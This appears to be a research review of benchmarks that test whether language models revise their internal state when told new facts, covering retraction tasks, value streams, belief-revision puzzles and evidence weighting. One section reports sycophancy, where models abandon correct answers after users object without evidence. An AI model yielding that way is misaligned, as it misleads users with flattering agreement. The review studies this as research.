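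Comparing two versions is a good way to catch a model that gives the same answer to both. Gardner and colleagues tested a program that analyses grammar on sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program scored 95.7 per cent on a standard test of grammatical analysis, but its consistency on such pairs was 17.3 per cent. It almost always attached the phrase to the same word in both versions, even though the rest of the phrase had changed.

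Edited texts might be harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, with different people writing and answering the items. On film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3 per cent on the originals and 93.9 per cent on the edited versions. The largest drop on any of the four datasets was 6.8 points. They also warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", which is true of PragWorld too, since a model that passes might still fail on untested edits.

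Flip and invariant accuracy have a forerunner in CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should shift the output in a particular direction. Both tests check how two outputs relate, so the tester doesn't need to know whether either is correct (*Test It Before You Trust It*, 2025). When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets about airlines, one commercial program's sentiment label changed in 20.8 per cent of cases.

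Irrelevant changes can still affect newer models. *perturber* (2026) lists science questions that a model answered correctly until the researchers doubled a space, added a typo or swapped two easily confused words. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show why a test like PragWorld would benefit from a third version of each conversation, with an edit that changes no facts. If a model's answer changes just as often after a doubled space as after "two" becomes "three", its errors after the number changes are poor evidence about how well it understands quantities.

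CheckList also included texts in which something changes partway through, such as "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it". Three commercial programs misjudged between 37 and 42 per cent of these. Each text includes both the old and the new opinion, whereas the pairs in PragWorld don't put old and new information in the same text.

### What happens inside the models

Vashistha and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that respond to an alteration. One of their analyses uses patching. Suppose that the correct answer is "no" for the original conversation and "yes" for the altered one. They patch the residual stream at one layer from the altered conversation into the run on the original, and measure how much more probable "yes" becomes. For layer ℓ, this direct effect is

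DE(ℓ) = P(ŷ | x, q; patch at ℓ) − P(ŷ | x, q),

where x is the original conversation, q is the question, and ŷ is the correct answer for the altered conversation. If the probability of "yes" is normally 0.1 and rises to 0.7 with the patch, the direct effect is 0.6. The researchers replace activations only at tokens that line up between the two versions. The altered word itself stays out of the patch, but later tokens have already taken in information from it through attention.

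In a fine-tuned version of Phi-3.5-mini, patching had little effect up to layer 16 and a large effect at layer 17. This suggests that by layer 17, the activations at the shared tokens carry the difference between the two conversations in a form the model can use for its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the altered answer rose at layer 5 and dropped sharply between layers 15 and 16. This drop is hard to explain if the patch includes the last token, because a patch in a late layer leaves little computation that could restore the original answer. The published curves come from single conversations that the researchers picked, so they illustrate the method but don't establish a general pattern.

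For the other analysis, the researchers switched off the MLP in one layer at a time by setting its output to zero, then measured the model's accuracy on the whole dataset. They called a layer useful if accuracy fell below normal without its MLP, and harmful if accuracy rose above normal. In Phi-3.5-mini, layers 2, 9 and 16 were useful, and layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 were harmful.

On their project page, Vashistha and colleagues describe useful layers as "encoding valid state updates" and harmful ones as encoding spurious signals or shortcuts, but their definitions don't support this. The definitions use total accuracy over the original and altered versions together, so a layer could count as harmful even if switching it off helped only with the originals. They also set no minimum difference, so a layer counts as harmful if switching it off produces one more correct answer. With dozens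 of layers to try, some will meet that definition by chance.

A real gain could also have a more ordinary explanation. Phi-3.5-mini answers "no" too often. If the MLP in some layer pushes it towards "no" regardless of the conversation, switching off that MLP will raise accuracy without affecting what the model represents about the oranges. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found parts of the MLPs in Llama-2 7B that behave this way, favouring certain answers, such as "positive" over "negative", whatever the input. Removing biased parts of the MLPs and attention steps improved accuracy across 12 datasets.

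Switching off parts of a model can also help in tasks where no fact changes. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers models that answer questions about images. In one of them, disabling the attention step in a single layer could raise accuracy by more than 5 per cent on 54.1 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that complete computer code, where switching off a few attention components helped and switching off many ruined performance. Neither result carries over directly to PragWorld, because both concern attention, and Liu and colleagues found that disabling even one MLP badly damaged their models. But both results show that a gain after switching off a component is not specific to failed updating.

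A researcher would have to show two things to connect a layer with updating: that switching it off helps more with answer-changing alterations than with the originals, and that the gain remains when "yes" and "no" answers are weighted equally. Vashistha and colleagues compared the kinds of alteration, but they did so by comparing accuracies on separate conversations. They found that the harmful layers affected changes from "and" to "or" the most and swaps the least.

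They then fine-tuned models with an extra penalty on the activity of harmful layers, or with an extra reward for useful layers that predict the right answer. Afterwards, switching off any single MLP lowered accuracy, so the fine-tuned models no longer had layers that were harmful by this definition, but this doesn't show that they had become better at updating.

### Does the model have to revise anything?

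The main objection to PragWorld as a test of malleability is that its altered conversations replace the originals. When the model processes the version in which Noah left oranges in the garage, its input doesn't include the version in which he didn't, so it has no earlier state to revise.

Both halves of the test check the fidelity equation on two similar texts, but neither checks the update equation. A model that never updated its internal state could therefore score perfectly on pairs of opening descriptions.

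*Factuality Evaluation Using Reasoning and World Modeling* (Vashistha, 2026) describes the project as tracing how models' internal world models "update facts in light of new information". This description partly fits, because each turn of a conversation adds to what the model has to represent. But that is equally true of the original and the altered version, so the score can't distinguish a model that failed to take in a later turn from one that misread the conversation from the start.

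Revising an old text differs from reading a fresh one, even though a transformer computes its activations from whatever text it has in both cases. A text that contains a correction still contains the original statement, and the model has to override it. PragWorld's altered version contains nothing to override, so a model could handle it easily and still make old-value errors whenever both statements are present. Guo and colleagues designed their benchmark to account for this difference. It keeps the earlier versions in the context and includes matching texts that state only the final situation and ask the same question.

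PragWorld tests an ability that updating requires. Suppose a model answers "no" when Noah didn't leave the oranges and "yes" when he did, and does so reliably across many such pairs. Because the two texts are otherwise almost identical, the model must have preserved the difference between "didn't" and "did" through to its answer. This is evidence of expressiveness, and of fidelity on both texts. A model that can't do this with two separate texts is unlikely to do it when one statement corrects the other.

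A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a test of updating. Vashistha and colleagues cut off 15 of the original conversations at three or four points, so that each longer piece contained the shorter ones plus some new turns. They asked 364 yes-or-no questions about the people and objects mentioned, and "yes" was the right answer to half of them. GPT-3.5 got 86 per cent right, Llama-3.1-8B 85 per cent and Phi-3.5-mini 82 per cent. The two smallest models scored close to 50 per cent, which a model would get by always giving the same answer. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 52 to 72 per cent after fine-tuning.

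GPT-3.5 did much better here than on the main benchmark, where it scored 71 per cent. So it could recall most of what the conversations stated, and many of its errors on the main benchmark probably had other causes, such as difficulty judging what a character is sure about.

This design fits the update equation because each longer piece continues a shorter one. A researcher could ask the same question before and after a new turn and count how often a correct answer stays correct or changes as it should. But the paper reports only totals over all the pieces, so readers can't calculate that rate. In the conversations it prints, later turns mostly add facts about other people and objects and seldom overturn earlier statements. A model that remembered every statement but couldn't replace an old one with a new one might therefore score almost as well as a model that could.

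## Tests that revise a fact within one conversation

Researchers test whether a model can override an old fact by leaving that fact in the conversation and adding new information after it. The new information may replace the fact, withdraw a reason for believing it, or merely object to it. The correct response differs from case to case, which is much of the reason these tests are hard to interpret.

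### Replacing the same value many times

In the simplest design, one variable takes a series of values and the model has to give the latest. For example, a hospital log might record a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Each reading replaces the one before it, so the theoretical limits on tracking swaps don't apply. Psychologists use similar tasks to study proactive interference, in which earlier memories make later ones harder to recall.

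Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, ran this test on a much larger scale. They gave each of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", between 3 and 400 values in shuffled order. With 400 values per category, the model read 18,400 pairs like "tools: plunger" and then had to give the latest value for every category. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values, so going from 10 values to 20 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Nearly all the mid-sized models started at 100 per cent and reached zero by 400 values, while the largest models declined more slowly.

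The wrong answers changed as the number of values per category grew. With few values, the models mostly gave one from just before the final value. With more, they gave values from much earlier in the stream, and with the most, they increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

Adding values also lengthens the text, so Wang and Sun ran a control. They fixed the stream at 46 categories with 125 or 350 values each and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when reporting two categories but scored below 5 per cent when reporting all 46, so length alone can't explain the failures. But the number of old values per category was also fixed, so this control measures the effect of giving many answers at once, not of having many old values to ignore. The old-value errors are better evidence of interference. A cleaner control would replace the old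 values with unrelated text of the same length.

Telling a model partway through to forget all previous updates to a category barely helped. Accuracy at 100 values changed by less than ten percentage points, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked better. In the exchange, a user asks for the current values, an assistant gives made-up ones, and the user starts a new batch of updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values per category as it normally did on 30 to 45.

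These experiments ended in May 2025, and newer models can probably handle heavier loads. However, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still gave wrong current values on complex histories.

A model could fail this test because it favours old values or because it can't find anything in such a long stream. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tried to separate these causes in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* by asking 39 models for either the first or the latest value in identical streams. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 per cent on both questions. With 300, it was 25 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the latest. All 39 models scored higher overall on first values.

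When models got the latest value wrong, they gave another value of the same category 56 per cent of the time and no value 43 per cent of the time. Only 0.2 per cent of the errors were values that had never appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the invented values that Wang and Sun saw at heavy loads.

Some of these failures may have little to do with interference. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 out of about 188 for first values but only 22.0 for latest values, the same as o4-mini. A model would score exactly 22.0 if it was always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more. But a model that can recall the first of 300 values can very likely find the last of ten. These models may instead have run out of room for their answers, or answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

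Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the preference for early values comes from how attention works in transformers, but acknowledge that they tested only behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest ones, so the preference can be small in a transformer.

### Withdrawing a reason for an answer

In the streams of values, the latest value is always the right answer. A retraction is harder to handle with a fixed rule, because it may or may not change the right answer.

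Park and colleagues tested this with a simple selection task. The model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the right answer would change to A.

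The researchers gave this task to ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging in size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's first answer stayed in the conversation. Almost all the first answers were correct, so accuracy after the withdrawal is nearly the same as accuracy among cases where the first answer was correct. It averaged 93.1 per cent where the answer should change but only 46.7 per cent where it should stay the same.

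A test needs both kinds of case because a fixed habit can produce a perfect score on either one. These are percentages of correct answers after the withdrawal, first for three imaginary models and then for real ones:

| Model | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats its first answer | 100 | 0 |
| Always drops its first choice and takes the best of the rest | 0 | 100 |
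| Compares all the scores again | 100 | 100 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Average of all ten | 46.7 | 93.1 |

OLMo-3-7B behaves almost exactly like the imaginary model that always drops its first choice, yet it would look about as good as Qwen3-32B on a test with only answer-changing cases. The models also vary widely around the average. On the answer-preserving cases, four of the ten scored below 20 per cent and four above 75.

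Letting the models write a brief reason before answering raised their average on the answer-preserving cases from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent, but barely changed their average on the answer-changing cases, which was 91.8 per cent. The written reasons suggest one source of error. In one example, candidate S loses priority but still has the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models chose X for having "the highest score at 774", apparently treating S's loss of priority as removal from the contest.

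Park and colleagues also adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements, such as Mary going to the kitchen and then to the garden. Withdrawing the second report means she is still in the kitchen, while withdrawing the first doesn't change where she is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model has to judge whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. For example, it might read that Anne is blue and kind, that blue people are quiet, and that kind people are quiet. Withdrawing the statement that she is blue doesn't change the conclusion that she is quiet, because she is still kind.

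| Dataset | First answer | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On these datasets the models often got the first question wrong, so the later figures do not show how often they correctly updated a correct answer. On FOLIO, the models did better after an answer-changing withdrawal (81.3 per cent) than before it (63.1). Correctly updating the answers that were right at first could not produce that rise. In the answer-changing cases of FOLIO and ProofWriter, the right answer after the withdrawal is always "unknown", so a model that answers "unknown" after any withdrawal gets all of them right. Gemma-3-4B seems to do this on FOLIO, where it scored 89.8 per cent on the answer-changing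 cases and 7.2 per cent on the others.

bAbI is the dataset most like the story of Noah's oranges. On it, by contrast, the models without reasoning did slightly worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same. So they don't overreact to withdrawals on every task, and a result from one task is weak evidence about another.

Prompting made little difference. For five of the models, an instruction to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answer-preserving cases by an average of 3.2 points across the four datasets, while general advice to answer carefully raised it by 1.4. On the candidate task the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the benefit there may have come from asking the models to be careful.

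Fine-tuning helped far more, but mainly on the task the models were trained on. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the answer-preserving candidate cases rose from 17.1 to 99.8 per cent. On the other three datasets, models fine-tuned on the candidate task gained only 2 to 6 points on average on answer-preserving cases, and they lost 3.6 points on FOLIO's answer-changing cases. If the training had taught the models a general method of checking what evidence remains, their accuracy on the other datasets should have improved more.

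### Updating too much and too little

A model under-updates if it keeps an old fact that new information has replaced, and over-updates if it changes something that the new information gives it no reason to change. Old-value errors usually indicate under-updating, while abandoning candidate B is over-updating. The same model can do both. *AGM-Bench* used the rules of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson to score seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios. It found that after repeated revisions, the models kept retracted information and also dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect.

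Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built a benchmark of puzzles that measures the two faults separately. Each puzzle has a fixed list of hypotheses. At each turn the model receives evidence and has to list every hypothesis that still fits, and a program works out the correct list. In one kind of puzzle, the hypotheses are rules about three numbers, such as "the numbers are in ascending order" or "their sum is greater than 10". If the model learns that 3, 8, 1 follows the hidden rule, it should rule out ascending order. If it learns in a later turn that 3, 8, 1 actually breaks the rule, it should restore ascending order to the list and rule out the hypothesis about the sum. In the other kind, the hypotheses are faults in an electrical circuit and the evidence consists of instrument readings.

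Xu and colleagues count three types of failure:

- In a failed stay, the new evidence is redundant and the correct list stays the same, but the model gives a wrong list.
- In a failed update, a correction to earlier evidence changes the correct list, and the model does not give the new one.
- In a failed isolation, the model gives the right list normally but a wrong one when the conversation also contains irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority.

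They tested Qwen3.5-9B as it was, then with detailed instructions for tracking the evidence, and then after training it with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for lists that overlapped with the correct one. The figures are failure rates in per cent.

| Version of the model | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
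| Original | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| With instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on the other kind of puzzle | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on the same kind of puzzle | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

Xu and colleagues ran each conversation several times and counted it as a failure if any run failed, so the original model's failure rates overstate how often it fails in a single run. With five runs, a model that had a 20 per cent chance of failing each run would have a failure rate of 67 per cent. The isolation figures are also based on only 43 conversations for each kind of puzzle.

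A more basic problem is that the stay and update rates appear to count any wrong list, even from a model that was wrong all along. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed 97 to 99 per cent of the time on every measure. It seems more likely that this model couldn't solve the puzzles than that it had three separate faults in updating.

The effect of training is more informative, because isolation failures fell sharply even though the training conversations contained no irrelevant remarks. The gains also carried over from one kind of puzzle to the other, much more than they did between the datasets of Park and colleagues. This may be because both kinds of puzzle require going through a list and crossing out whatever conflicts with the evidence.

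### Objections that contain no evidence

A change of answer is a sign of malleability only if the new information supports it. Suppose a model correctly answers that the oranges are in the kitchen, and the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply gives no reason to think the oranges are anywhere else, so T(s, u) = s in the update equation. If the model changes its answer to the garage, it has over-updated.

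Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported-yielding", in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information, from "rational-updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. As the title indicates, training a model out of the first can impair the second. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test of sycophancy alone, or on a test whose retractions all leave the correct answer unchanged, even though it would never correct a wrong answer in response to evidence.

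The line between sycophancy and justified updating is not always sharp. A user who objects, "I've just been in the kitchen and they aren't there," is also giving the model evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore treats sycophancy about facts as a matter of degree, in which the model moves further towards the user's view than the user's words justify as evidence. Reducing this kind of sycophancy without also reducing useful updating remains an open problem.

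### Changes of mind that the user accepts or rejects

People often suggest a change and then decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether models can tell a requirement that someone has mentioned from one that is in force. In one example, a user asks for the cost of four bags, which is $300, and then suggests buying two instead. The answer becomes $150 if the user accepts the change but stays at $300 if the user rejects it.

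They built 414 tasks like this one, involving arithmetic, computer code, database queries and instructions to software tools. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did several versions of each task. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Version | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Changed task, stated directly | 90.9 | not tested |
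| Original task with two extra clarifications | not tested | 51.0 |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.2 | 47.4 |

Spreading the task over several turns causes by far the largest loss, about 36 points, and this loss has nothing to do with changing facts. Over several turns, an accepted change lowers the score by another 5.6 points and a rejected one by 8.1. But extra clarifications that change nothing lower it by 4.4 points, so only 1.1 points of the loss for accepted changes and 3.6 for rejected ones seem specific to a change of mind. The single-message versions provide stronger evidence. Putting a proposal and a decision in one message lowers the score by 5.7 points when the user accepts and 7.5 when the user rejects, although a message with neutral clarifications would have been a useful comparison here too.

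Rejected changes are harder for models than accepted ones in both formats, as one would expect if a model tends to treat whatever the user mentioned last as in force. Chen and colleagues looked at the tasks that a model got right in the original conversation but wrong after a change. The rejected proposal appeared in 60 per cent of the wrong responses after a rejection, while the old requirement appeared in 31 per cent of those after an acceptance. Signs of over-updating were therefore more common than signs of under-updating, whereas the long streams of values might suggest the reverse.

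The effect of rejections also accumulates. In four of the models, accuracy was 20.8 points lower after four rejected proposals than in the original conversation, and 8.1 points lower after four rounds of clarification.

The researchers then trained four models to answer the full conversation as they would answer a single message containing only the current requirements. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points, but it rose by 13.3 points on the original conversations, where the user never proposes a change. Much of what the models learned was therefore how to combine the parts of a task given over several messages.

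### The same conflict in one message and in several

The format of a test can change its result even when the facts stay the same. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, each with a sentence stating a wrong answer. In the single-message version, the prompt restates the model's earlier answer, states the wrong answer and repeats the question. In the multi-turn version, the model's earlier answer appears as its own turn, and the user's next message states the wrong answer.

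GPT-5.5 adopted the new answer 98.2 per cent of the time in the single-message version but 84.0 per cent of the time over several turns. The rate also fell for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 94.2 to 85.1 per cent, and for DeepSeek V3, from 80.2 to 53.4. It barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose slightly for Llama 4 Maverick, from 70.0 to 72.5. In the multi-turn version, GPT-5.5 adopted the new answer on 94.6 per cent of the questions about obscure subjects but on only 71.0 per cent of those about well-known ones, a difference that the single-message version did not show.

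Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, since a model may treat its own earlier turn as a commitment but a reminder from the user as just more text. This is plausible, but the wording of the prompts could also matter, because only the multi-turn version includes a statement that a new source disagrees, which might make a model more careful. About a quarter of DeepSeek's multi-turn responses gave neither the old answer nor the new one, so its lower figure does not mean that it mostly kept its old answer.

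It is also unclear which of these figures is better, because the new statements are false and a model that adopts them follows its context but becomes less accurate. In a further experiment on 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models which source to trust. All five models adopted the document's answer every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they adopted it at rates from 6 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 71 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Without such an instruction, the test measures how readily a model adopts the document's answer, but there is no agreed right answer to score it against.

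### Why an old answer does not reveal its cause

All the tests in this section score an outdated answer the same way, whether the model failed to update its internal state or updated it but didn't use it.

Some results hint that the right information was available to the models. Wang and Sun asked models to describe where the answers would be in the stream before answering. The models correctly replied that the latest values were at the end, but were then no better at reporting them. Xu and colleagues asked models to rank the hypotheses, and found that a model sometimes ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it out of its list of hypotheses that fit the evidence.

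But the model produces the ranking in answer to a different question, and the evidence is still in its context, so it may work out something for the ranking that it never worked out for the list. The benefit of brief reasoning in the retraction study is ambiguous for the same reason. The models may already have had the right answer and needed the extra steps to express it, or they may have first compared the scores while writing.

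Wu raises a similar doubt about experiments in which a model abandons its answer after a user objects. These experiments don't independently establish what the model believed at the start, what it took the objection as evidence of, or how its answers relate to its beliefs. A model might switch from "kitchen" to "garage" because it now represents the oranges as in the garage, or because it has learned to agree with people who object. In the second case, its activations could still link the oranges to the kitchen.

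## Tests that give the same new evidence to different states

Two stories can have the same correct answer now and different correct answers after the same new event. Suppose the oranges are in the kitchen in both stories, but on the table in one and in Noah's bag in the other. The correct answer to which room the oranges are in is "kitchen" both times. If Noah then carries his bag into the garage, the answer stays "kitchen" in the first story and becomes "garage" in the second. A model could have answered the first question correctly with an internal state that left out the bag, and the test would not reveal the omission until Noah moved the bag.

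Researchers can therefore compare states without looking inside the model. They add the same continuation to different histories and check whether the model's responses agree or differ as they should. In the update equation, they keep the new sentence u fixed and vary the earlier text x.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

The idea comes from the theory of finite automata, which are imaginary machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. One example has four rooms in a row, A, B, C and D. Someone starts in A and can step left or right, but not past either end.

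| Room | Is "left" possible? | Is "right" possible? | Is "right, right" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | no | no |

Rooms B and C allow the same next steps, so a one-step test can't distinguish them, but a test of two steps to the right can. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end in B, so the same continuations are possible after both.

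The Myhill–Nerode theorem generalises this. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the possible sequences if and only if there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so a state is defined entirely by what can follow it. The example needs four states for the rooms and a fifth for sequences that have already gone past an end.

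### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to design tests for models that predict sequences. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model's next step was legal, which can be far too easy. In the paper's example, a game like Connect-4 but with 1,000 rows, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column the same probability uses no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

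They proposed two tests that use longer continuations:

- Sequence compression takes two histories that lead to the same state. The model passes if it treats the same continuations as possible after both.
- Sequence distinction takes two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model recognises, and precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are real.

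A continuation counts as possible for the model if the model gives every step a probability above 1 per cent. The distinction test is close to a test of expressiveness, because a model fails it by treating different situations as the same.

The researchers converted records of taxi rides in Manhattan into directions such as "north, north-east, east" on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The figures are percentages.

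| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 10 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 8 | 0 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100 | 5 | 37 | 24 | 96 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips, but its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent when only one turn in a hundred was a detour. The model trained on random walks, which had seen many odd routes, handled detours much better.

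Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 21 per cent on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were possible. The best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 53 per cent.

### What later work found in the taxi models

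These models are now old, and later researchers have mostly used the taxi routes to test new training methods. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that ordinary training does not push a transformer to compress the past into a single summary, because the transformer can look back at any earlier token. They added an objective that trains the model to predict its activations after the next token from its current activations and that token. They proved that a model that perfectly meets both this objective and the usual one has a "belief state", which is as useful as the full history for predicting everything that follows. On the taxi routes, their method was more robust to detours than the other training methods they compared. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*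 (2026) also reports better robustness to detours from training models to predict several tokens ahead.

Vafa and colleagues concluded from its failures that the original model, trained on random walks, was far from having learned the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's activations and found that it did have an accurate map. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected from the compression test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes, including the 94 pairs on which the model failed the test.

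The failures occurred during the continuations. In many of these, the taxi had already travelled a long way but was still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training. The signal for the current intersection then weakened, and signals for other intersections could overwhelm it. When the researchers lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the correct intersection could still be read from the activations at the end of both routes in 99.8 per cent of cases. In one common type of failure, strengthening the signal for the true intersection reduced the probability of an illegal move by 56 per cent.

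A model can therefore fail a compression test because it can't handle the continuation, even if it represented both histories correctly. One way to check this is to give the model the same continuation from an easier starting point. Beckmann and colleagues concentrated on the best of the three taxi models, so their finding doesn't explain why the other two failed after a few detours.

### Questions chosen after the state has formed

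Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary language models in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They saved a model's activations after it read a text, before choosing a question, so the activations could not depend on the question. They call the possible continuations forked futures. Their texts describe relations, proofs or small computer programs. For example, two programs might both have the value 3 in register A but different values in register B. The model should give the same answer about A for both programs, but different answers if the next instruction copies B into A.

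They compared several ways to compress the state, including one summary for all later operations and a separate summary for each, to find out whether different operations draw on the same information in the state. The single summary gave the shortest description of the model's later responses, shorter than the next best by 0.216 nats for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.294 nats for Llama-3-8B (a nat is about 1.44 bits). All the methods reproduced the responses about equally accurately.

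As a check, Ma and colleagues applied their method to 16 small transformers that they had built to work in known ways. It identified 14 correctly, but it wrongly found a single shared summary in one of the 12 models that lacked one. This error rate of 8.3 per cent exceeded their limit of 5 per cent. They also note that new operations could reveal differences between states that their chosen operations missed.

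### How much evidence is behind a prediction

So far, the new information has either been consistent with a state or not. When the evidence is uncertain, two states can make the same prediction and still need to update by different amounts. The standard example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads.

Let θ be the coin's probability of heads. Before any tosses, a uniform prior treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of θ, with each value counted according to how well it explains the tosses so far:

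p = ∫ θ^(k+1) (1 − θ)^(n−k) dθ ÷ ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so both predictions are 0.5. Now suppose 16 more tosses produce 12 heads. The predictions become

(1 + 12 + 1)/(2 + 16 + 2) = 14/20 = 0.70

and

(20 + 12 + 1)/(40 + 16 + 2) = 33/58 ≈ 0.57.

The same evidence moves the first prediction almost three times as far as the second. A model that stored only "0.5" could not get both updates right.

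Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate a belief's content (its current prediction) from its evidence weight (the number of new observations the prediction is worth). This weight should be 2 in the first case and 40 in the second.

They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters and set the models' beliefs in six ways:

- They showed the model a record of individual tosses.
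- They summarised the same tosses as a count of heads and tails.
- They told the model that a source had reported a certain probability, and how accurate the source had been in the past.
- They instructed the model to assume a certain probability.
- They steered the model by adding a vector to its activations.
- They transplanted activations from the end of a long record into a short one.

They also measured the beliefs in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the text. The estimate is its answer to a question about the coin, usually how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. For an ideal observer the two measures would agree, but for some models they did not. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses strongly affected the continuation but hardly affected the estimate, whereas a reported probability did the opposite. It is therefore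 unclear which measure to call the model's belief.

### Measuring evidence weight

To measure evidence weight, Li and colleagues varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence, π, and in m new tosses, κ. They then fitted the model's predictions after the new tosses to

p = c + aπ + Sκ.

Here a is how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, S is how much the new evidence affects it, and c is a constant. The evidence weight is

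w = m a / S.

An ideal observer with n old tosses predicts (1 + nπ + mκ)/(n + m + 2). So a is n/(n + m + 2), S is m/(n + m + 2), and w is n. For 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is about 0.78, S is about 0.20, and w is 64. If a model shrinks all its answers towards 0.5, a and S fall by the same factor and w stays the same. w doesn't depend on the prior either, so it would still be 64 for an observer who began with a firm belief that the coin was fair.

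These are the evidence weights of 64 tosses in five of the models, when they answered without reasoning first. The correct value is always 64. The models estimated the expected number of heads in 100 tosses for one question and the probability of heads on the next toss for the other.

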